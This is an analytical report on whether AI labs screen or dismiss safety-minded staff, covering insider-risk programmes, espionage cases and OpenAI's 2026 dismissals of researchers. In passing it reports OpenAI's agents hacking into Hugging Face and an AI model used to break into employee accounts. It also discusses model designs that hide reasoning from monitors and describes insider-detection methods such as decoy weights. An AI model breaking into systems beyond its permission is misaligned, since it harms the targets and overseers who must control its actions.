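The advertisement that mentions activism comes closest to a belief-based criterion. The American Prospect reported in September 2026 that the analyst would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, and that the advertisement listed activism alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states. Boguslaw's investigation, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (2026), describes monitoring of protests near the company's offices and executives. He calls this a "pre-crime" approach because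 the company tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who feared that companies facing more public hostility would report too many people, including some whom the police should leave alone.

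There is a reasonable security case for some monitoring of activism. One alert reached Anthropic an hour before a protest in a city an executive was travelling to, which gave the security team time to change the executive's route. A security team can keep an executive away from an angry crowd without assuming the protesters are criminals. But activism is mostly lawful, and listing it as a threat encourages analysts to watch people because of the cause they support as well as what they do.

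Monitoring aimed at outsiders could also pick up Anthropic's employees, even if nobody intended it to. For example, an analyst collecting photographs of a protest outside the office might recognise a colleague in the crowd. If the analyst passed the colleague's name to the insider-risk team, the monitoring would become a check on an employee's associations. There is no evidence that this has happened. A written rule about what analysts must do when they come across a colleague would help prevent it.

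Other Anthropic job advertisements put more weight on conduct. Anthropic was already advertising for an analyst to investigate "persons of concern" before the April attack. A version of the advertisement from after the attack adds that the analyst should look for patterns of concerning behaviour, signs of escalation towards violence, and mitigating factors.

Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* appears on a jobs page of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as one of its main causes. This is weak evidence that Anthropic is not suspicious of the safety community, because a company that regarded the movement as a security problem would probably not want to recruit investigators from it. However, the movement's site may have listed the vacancy without Anthropic's help.

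The Wall Street Journal also found that some technology leaders now keep quiet about AI to avoid attention, and that industry leaders who used to issue dire warnings about unemployment now praise AI's benefits. If leaders also became reluctant to talk about catastrophe, employees who kept doing so would stand out more, even if the lab's rules stayed the same.

### How much the lack of evidence proves

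Labs keep personnel decisions confidential, often for good reasons, such as protecting an employee who turns out to be innocent. Rejected applicants usually don't know whether their opinions were discussed. The lack of any public record of belief-based screening is therefore weaker evidence against a quiet practice than against a formal rule.

In a made-up example, someone starts with a 30% estimate that a lab screens staff for fears about AI. Recruiters and managers would all have to know about a written rule, so it might have an 80% chance of becoming public within a few months. If nothing came out, the estimate should fall to about 8%. But if a few managers were quietly passing over worried applicants, the chance of discovery might be 20%, and hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to about 26%.

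Most of the documented measures are Anthropic's, although the April attack was on OpenAI. This may be because journalists had more information about Anthropic, not because it reacted more strongly. An Anthropic spokesman described the company's procedures, while OpenAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal's questions.

### Why timing does not establish cause

Much of the security that now looks like a response to the attack began earlier. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and was advertising for someone to search social media and the dark web for threats before the November 2025 lockdown. The trend also extends beyond AI labs. The share of S&P 500 technology companies that disclosed spending on executive protection rose from 26.8% in 2021 to 38.1% in 2025. A lab that became much richer and better known over those years would probably have hired more guards even without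 the attack.

Public hostility could also cause both the violence and any hardening inside the labs. In a Quinnipiac University survey in March 2026, before the attack, 55% of American adults said AI was doing more harm than good. An unpopular company may attract more threats, and it may also become defensive towards its internal critics because it fears bad publicity or new laws. Threats and defensiveness would then rise together even if the threats had no effect on how managers treated their staff.

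Employee crimes that have nothing to do with views on AI can also prompt tighter controls. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). If OpenAI now vets its engineers more closely, that arrest is at least as likely a reason as the petrol bomb a stranger threw six months earlier.

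## What AI labs' insider-risk programmes look for

The labs had insider-risk programmes well before the April 2026 attack, and their main worry was espionage. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2024), the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other Silicon Valley companies had tightened their checks on staff and job applicants. US officials had been warning about Chinese spying, and the companies feared that foreign governments would use compromised employees to reach their data.

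Any evidence that labs now also look for employees who fear AI might appear in their job advertisements, safety policies and public statements, or in the court cases against former employees. These sources describe the insider-risk programmes in some detail but contain very little about anyone's opinions.

### How a programme works, from application to dismissal

In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator to "detect, analyze, and mitigate potential insider threats by correlating data from various sources". The investigator would also develop early-warning indicators, make discreet inquiries with the legal and personnel departments, train staff, and help other teams set up controls to stop sensitive data from leaving the company. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* treats the job as a response to leaks, though the same duties would also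 cover spying.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer list of the controls it planned for more dangerous future models. The list, which is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), was not binding, but the company said many of the measures were already in place. Together with OpenAI's advertisement, it gives a fair idea of how a programme works.

The checks start with job applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened to it, whereas companies tend to list every conceivable danger in such filings because investors may sue over omissions. A recruiter can uncover a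 false identity by checking documents, calling former employers and meeting the applicant in person, without asking about the applicant's opinions.

Once someone joins, the lab limits what they can access. Anthropic planned several clearance levels, with permissions that depended on the job. To get temporary access to model weights, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get approval. Researchers would otherwise use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights.

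Such limits affect safety researchers more than most of their colleagues, since many of them work with unreleased models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends that labs vet foreign employees according to their access. Most would need only a simple check. Labs would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or test models for weapons-related abilities, and would apply the strictest scrutiny to the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. A lab that applied this to all its staff would vet many safety researchers unusually closely without asking what they thought about AI, though some might still take it as distrust.

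Company systems record what employees do. OpenAI wanted an investigator fluent in SIEM tools, which gather security logs from many systems in one place, and in user behaviour analytics, which detects departures from a person's usual pattern. If an engineer who normally opens forty files a day opened four thousand on a Sunday night, the software would raise an alert, and an analyst would have to find out whether the engineer was copying code for a new employer or working to a deadline.

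Anthropic also planned to plant decoys, including fake model weights. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is less likely to be a false alarm. A decoy is also an almost purely conduct-based test, because it flags anyone who opens it, whatever they believe.

If no innocent explanation remains, the investigator consults the legal and personnel departments. Lawyers can advise on what the company may examine, such as whether it can search an employee's own phone. Personnel staff may know that the employee has just resigned or is in a dispute with her manager. Managers can then drop the matter, cut her access, dismiss her or call the police.

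An insider-risk programme could end up screening for employees' beliefs, because whoever chooses the early-warning indicators could as easily include "attends protests" as "downloads large files". Reports from colleagues could have the same effect. Anthropic planned to teach employees about insider risk and encourage them to report it, and a nervous colleague might report an unsettling conversation about extinction. OpenAI's advertisement, as MSPoweruser describes it, did not specify the indicators, and neither did Anthropic's list.

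### What Anthropic promises about insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public commitment to match its precautions to the danger its models pose. Earlier versions did this mainly through AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, sets of measures that become stricter as models become more capable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard applied to any model that could, for instance, significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal the model's weights.

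On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its AI Safety Level 3 security standard to exclude more insiders from the standard's scope. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a very capable intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders compromised by a state. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the standard, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

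The change let Anthropic meet its own standard without showing that its weights were safe from a skilled employee, but the company told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it monitored insider risk. A critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its policy, including its insider protections. The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog, though it understated the change by calling it a "minor revision".

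Some critics wanted Anthropic to promise stronger security against its own employees, in part because they worry about AI catastrophe.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some demanding measures, such as RAND's Security Level 4, became industry-wide recommendations, although Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix.

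According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, though Reuters could not verify this. Level 3 is enough to stop ordinary criminal hackers but not the most capable states. newmoney's *Financial Times* adds that a higher level would require stricter controls on employees' access and could slow model development. Labs that want to keep out foreign intelligence services therefore have to restrict their own staff's access further.

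### Intelligence recruits and closed offices

By November 2026 the labs were tightening their security. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and had closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025. Meta kept its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents needed prior approval to visit.

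Anthropic recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company told the Financial Times that it had access controls and strict personnel vetting. It warned in its stock-market filing that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure employees after they joined. Constantin links the hiring at both companies to state espionage, and describes the measures without mentioning activists or employees' fears about AI.

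Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, and a lab worried about espionage needs that knowledge. But they may also be used to judging a person's loyalties. The US government's security-clearance guidelines cover "foreign preference" as well as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and Just Security suggests that labs adapt them for the most sensitive jobs. Someone trained to ask whether a colleague prefers another country might find it natural to ask whether she prefers the safety movement to her employer. The Financial Times's findings, as Constantin relays them, don't indicate that Anthropic's recruits have asked this.

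The government is also pushing for tighter security. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that AI companies must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable. A June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies could support AI companies.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share two of its models with any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

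This closely parallels the prediction about safety-motivated employees. A category of employees lost access because of fear of an outside threat, regardless of what any of them had done. But the category was defined by nationality, and the pressure came from the government rather than from the lab's own suspicions.

Officials had earlier suggested a broader ban on foreign employees using frontier models at US labs, but industry objections kept it out of an executive order. The labs had a strong reason to object, because about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Judging by petition signatures, safety-motivated employees are a much smaller group, so a lab might not fight as hard to keep them.

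### The cases behind the controls

The best-known theft case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced a four-count indictment accusing him of stealing trade secrets about AI while secretly working for two companies based in China. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that he is thought to have begun the thefts shortly after a Chinese AI start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV reports that in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI on China's behalf. It does not name him, but the arrest date and charges match Ding's.

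In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. The company alleges that he downloaded confidential material about its Grok models and left for a competitor. He also allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done, according to SC Media's September 2025 commentary *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, which treats the lawsuit as pending and cites no court finding against him.

The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan is the most recent of the three and best shows how a lab catches someone. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, joined the company in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Security footage allegedly showed him near the room several times, although he was not allowed in. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and checked behind the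 television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

Investigators also examined records of his searches. He had allegedly used a workplace AI tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations, and someone had used an account associated with his spouse to ask a chatbot how to build and hide a recorder. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI coordinated his dismissal with federal investigators to avoid interfering with the case, and says it has seen no sign that he accessed its code, customer data or model weights without permission.

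Prosecutors have charged the former OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations, not with espionage, and he has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But in a filing on 23 November, they said they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer, many of them about possible trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

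Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him the next day on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The government asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives 3 December as the hearing date.

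If the allegations are true, OpenAI's hiring checks did not stop him. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley and had been a senior engineer at Meta, which would reassure most recruiters. The charge came from evidence of his conduct, namely a colleague's discovery, camera footage and search records. Asking about his views on AI probably would not have helped, since none of the allegations against the three men involve fear of AI.

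However, these cases are not a representative sample of what labs investigate. A company has good reason to go to court or the FBI over stolen trade secrets. But if it suspects an employee of passing a safety concern to a journalist, it may prefer to dismiss her quietly, because a trial would publicise the document it wanted to keep secret. Court records will therefore tend to contain spies and employees who took secrets to a new employer, even if a lab spends much of its time looking for leakers.

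### Employees who asked for tighter security

Some of the pressure for stronger controls came from inside the labs. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board, in some cases before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees thought its controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

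One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into the repository after using one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' accounts. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights.

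In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company. He shared the memo with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

These warnings suggest that safety-motivated employees and security staff can share goals. A researcher who thinks a stolen model could kill millions of people has a strong reason to want the weights locked up. A lab that pushed out such people would lose some of its security team's best allies. But complaining to the board about security embarrasses managers, who may see the person as disloyal even if she is asking for what the security team wants.

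OpenAI has since acted on some of the concerns. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. This came soon after the Hacktron break-in and after OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face. Either incident would be a more obvious reason for the move than the petrol bomb in April. The company also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

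Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, labs may be slow to adopt any security measure that hinders researchers, including a belief-based screen, which would deprive them of skilled staff.

### What the labs have disclosed

| Lab | Threat | Checks disclosed | Ideology, activism or safety views as a criterion | Source |
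|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaks, hostile states and criminals | Investigators, behaviour analytics, limits on access to code, separate office areas | None in the 2024 job advertisement as reported | MSPoweruser, Constantin, NDTV |
| Anthropic | False applicants, and pressure on staff from states and competitors | Personnel vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring; decoy weights planned in 2024 | "Activism" in a 2026 advertisement for an analyst who would mainly watch outsiders; no mention of safety views in the 2024 list | Anthropic, Constantin, Clubic |
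| Google, including DeepMind | Chinese espionage | Tighter vetting of staff and applicants, reported in 2024 | Press accounts give no criteria | Vedomosti |
| Meta | State espionage | A closed building for its Superintelligence Lab | Press accounts give no criteria | Constantin |
| xAI | Theft by a departing engineer | None described in commentary on the lawsuit | Commentary gives no criteria | SC Media |

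The information about Google, Meta and xAI comes from reports about espionage and theft, where there was no particular reason to discuss employees' views on AI. The lack of any mention isn't evidence that these companies ignore such views. OpenAI's advertisement predates the April attack by more than two years, so it doesn't show what the company started looking for afterwards.

Anthropic's documents are more informative. The company used the word "activism" in a public job advertisement, so its recruiters evidently did not remove everything that might embarrass it. The absence of safety views from its published list of controls is therefore slightly more meaningful, though the list dates from 2024.

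Labs also have a good reason to keep their indicators secret, because a thief who knew how many downloads would trigger an alert could stay below the limit. Anthropic (2026) removed parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version. A rule against staff with safety concerns would be hard to hide in that version, since more than 500 of the company's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". But a security team would not normally put its indicators in a list of goals.

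Even a complete list of indicators would not show whether a lab applied them evenly. If safety researchers made up 5% of a lab's staff but 20% of the people it investigated, the gap could reflect bias, or it could arise because they handle unreleased models more often than most of their colleagues and so set off more alerts. A fair test would compare employees who have the same access but different views, and the lab would have to open its investigation records to someone outside the security team.

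## Safety researchers dismissed over alleged leaks

A lab that treated fear of AI as a security problem would probably start with leak inquiries, because worried employees have an obvious motive to leak. OpenAI has dismissed current or former safety researchers after such inquiries at least twice. It dismissed two in April 2024, and on 1 October 2026 news broke that it had dismissed three more. Almost all the evidence comes from the company's short statements and from the researchers, who have their reputations to defend.

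### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relays a report by the technology news site The Information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time there before moving to work on reasoning models.

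In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and then sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the time. He also said managers had told him he was being dismissed, and not just warned, because of the memo about Chinese infiltration that he had shared with some board members.

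In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, and most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign it, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Thezvi warns that this is only one side of the story and says OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later. The company later said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

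Even by his own account, he sent an internal document to people outside the company. An employer can reasonably object to that, since the person who wrote a document may misjudge which parts would be useful to a competitor. His claim about the memo is more serious. If it is true, the company would have warned him rather than dismissed him if he had not complained to the board about weak security.

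The staff letter that Aschenbrenner apparently did not sign probably matters less. About 95% of staff signed it, but Aschenbrenner and three safety-minded colleagues, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, appear not to have, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike led the superalignment team for another six months before resigning, and Kokotajlo also left voluntarily, so not signing was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, only two of whom the company had reportedly dismissed.

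Izmailov's dismissal is harder to explain by his views on safety. None of these accounts includes his version of events or mentions a quarrel between him and the leadership, and he had already left the team whose concerns might have brought him under suspicion.

### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang were working on

The three researchers in the 2026 case, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on teams that deal with safety and with making models follow people's intentions. Korbak and Balesni were best known for their work on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning. The position had support within major AI companies, and the paper's co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

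By the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel at OpenAI whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

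Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal by August. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it with him.

This work was bound to come close to trade secrets. A model's architecture is among the things a lab most wants to hide from competitors, and it also largely determines whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. Researchers at two organisations can agree in general terms that reasoning should stay readable, but they can't discuss whether a particular design keeps reasoning readable without revealing something about that design.

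Korbak's contact with Greenblatt was part of his job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and OpenAI made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation. The two men wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

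People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Neither position was unreasonable, but Korbak had argued for more openness with METR, whose contractor later came under suspicion.

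All three had also voiced their fears in public before they were dismissed, and thezvi collected some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had kept all three in sensitive work, although a screen based on beliefs would have flagged them.

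### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that people can't monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak.

The company's security team called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings, along with some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The accounts don't make clear whether they could have refused. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the researchers had set those chats to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate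 meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

Greenblatt told The Wall Street Journal that he had not passed confidential information to The Information and never shares it with reporters. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. METR has since hired Greenblatt as an employee, and both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously.

The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they look. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and anyone who fears that spies or hackers might get into his phone has a good reason to use it. An investigator would naturally wonder what a suspect had deleted from his chats with the suspected source of a leak, but the deletion also removed anything that might have cleared the researchers. Neither they nor OpenAI can use the missing messages to prove whether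 the chats were harmless.

The simultaneous meetings reveal even less. A company that suspects several employees of mishandling secrets has an ordinary reason to cut off their access at the same time, even if the suspicion is unfair and the meetings feel brutal to the people dismissed.

### The reasons each researcher says they heard

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. Both posts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak described the reason to The Wall Street Journal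 as contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni both said that OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages.

The difference between those versions matters because using an unapproved app is conduct, which a company can forbid to everyone. Talking "too much" to safety organisations is closer to an association, especially for an employee the company assigned to work with one of them. Exit calls are tense, and Balesni may have remembered only the blunt part of a longer explanation. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing its rule and the date staff learned of it, without revealing anything about Astra.

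Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, telling her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed access to the inbox for her work and still had it in September 2026, nearly a year after asking the company to remove it. That month, she says, she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents with anyone.

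OpenAI's spokeswoman then said that the company had no problem with the access itself. This rules out the most obvious explanation of the offence, but she did not give another. The company may object to how often Wang opened the inbox or to something she did with what she read, or it may have a separate complaint.

OpenAI has added little to these accounts. In its first statement, it accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its spokeswoman also told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that the researchers' use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals. If this is true, the researchers either were not told the full reasons or have not repeated them.

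The vagueness may have an innocent explanation. Thezvi points out that OpenAI reportedly told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. Lawyers who remembered this might well advise managers to give as little detail as possible. Specific public accusations could also expose the company to a defamation suit, or confirm to competitors which parts of the press reports were accurate. The silence is therefore less suspicious than it first seems, but it leaves the company's claims untested.

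### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety leaders. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", had talked to outside groups in coordination with board members and top executives, and were not the source of The Information's article. They also wrote that OpenAI's very public handling of the dismissals could make former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

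The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. Altman had made that promise on 12 September, less than three weeks before the news of the dismissals. The researchers also asked the company to keep its most advanced models monitorable, preserve open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones, and set clear rules for how employees may work with external safety organisations.

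OpenAI agreed with almost all of the recommendations. In an internal memo that the company shared with reporters, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with them and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company repeated publicly, after what it called a thorough investigation, that the three had violated clear policies.

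Balesni and Korbak disputed this. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, and Korbak pointed to his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking, according to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

The memo is weak evidence for either side, because a company that had dismissed people for dissent would also say that it welcomed dissent. OpenAI's later actions are more useful evidence. The researchers feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it later disclosed a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. OpenAI kept control over what they could publish, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

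Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests what clearer rules could look like. Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories. These included model architectures, which Anthropic said were especially likely to leak. The exception supports OpenAI's claim that designs need unusual protection, since a rival with a much larger share of openly worried staff also restricted sharing them. But Anthropic employees can read the exception before talking to METR, whereas Korbak says OpenAI still needs to write such rules.

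### The California attorney general's complaint

The press accounts mention no lawsuit by the three researchers and no independent finding about their dismissal. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents rather than the dismissals. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety.

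That allegation is about priorities, and a company can put speed before safety without punishing anyone who objects. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, which set out its main accusations, the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and withholding information from the attorney general's office. It does not accuse the company there of discouraging staff from raising concerns, and it does not mention the three dismissals. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them without claiming first-hand knowledge, and no court had ruled on them when it filed the suit.

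OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). One of those independent reports was the METR investigation for which Korbak had been the technical contact.

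The complaint gives labs a new reason to worry about outspoken staff, because it shows that the state can use an employee's public warning against her employer. To argue that the danger is urgent, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". This could make a lab less tolerant of such warnings even if no one there feared violence. Bonta sued after the dismissals, so the suit cannot have caused them.

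### Four explanations for the dismissals

The dismissals could have been ordinary leak enforcement, retaliation for dissent, a response to suspicion based on the researchers' beliefs or associations, or some mixture of these. Most of the known facts fit more than one of these explanations, so it helps to compare what each predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fact that would test it |
|---|---|---|
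| Ordinary leak enforcement | OpenAI investigates everyone who could have leaked, and gives the same penalty to staff without safety views who break the same rule. | Who else the investigators questioned, and how OpenAI has punished other unapproved use of Signal |
| Retaliation for dissent | The researchers would have kept their jobs if they had broken the same rules without criticising the company. | What managers wrote about the three before the leak |
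| Suspicion based on belief or association | Investigators pick suspects for their opinions or friends before they have evidence of conduct. | How the investigators came to suspect Greenblatt, and then the three |
| A mixture | Someone really breaks a rule, but opinions or earlier complaints affect who comes under investigation or how heavy the penalty is. | Whether anyone committed a similar breach and got only a warning |

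Leak enforcement is the simplest explanation for the 2026 dismissals. The Information published a report on a closely guarded subject, OpenAI opened an inquiry, and the people it dismissed had both an interest in that subject and contact with the man it suspected. It also questioned other employees. The explanation fits less well with the fact that OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. The inquiry began with a leak to the press and ended with dismissals for mishandling information. Honest investigations can shift in this way too, as when auditors looking for a missing payment find a different irregularity. But most people who have worked somewhere for a year have broken some rule, so the choice of whom to search can decide who loses a job.

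The case that the dismissals were retaliation rests on their timing and on who the three were. According to their letter, Korbak had argued with his superiors over METR's access, Balesni had lobbied against a type of design that might give the company an advantage, and Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing development down. Other evidence points against retaliation. OpenAI had endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, its chief scientist shared Balesni's and Korbak's worry about monitoring, and it had made Korbak its contact with METR when it could easily have chosen someone quieter. If managers wanted to punish dissent, they had passed up several earlier opportunities. They may have lost patience only when the argument reached Astra's design, which mattered far more to the business than a petition did.

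Korbak, Balesni and Wang were all safety researchers, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that OpenAI targeted people for worrying about AI. Suppose one OpenAI employee in thirty is as openly worried as they are. The chance that three employees picked at random would all be that worried is one in 27,000. But a leak inquiry doesn't pick at random. If the investigators had good reason to suspect Greenblatt, they would look at employees who both knew about the new designs and talked to him. If perhaps 80% of those people share his fears, the chance that any three of them would all be openly worried is about 51%.

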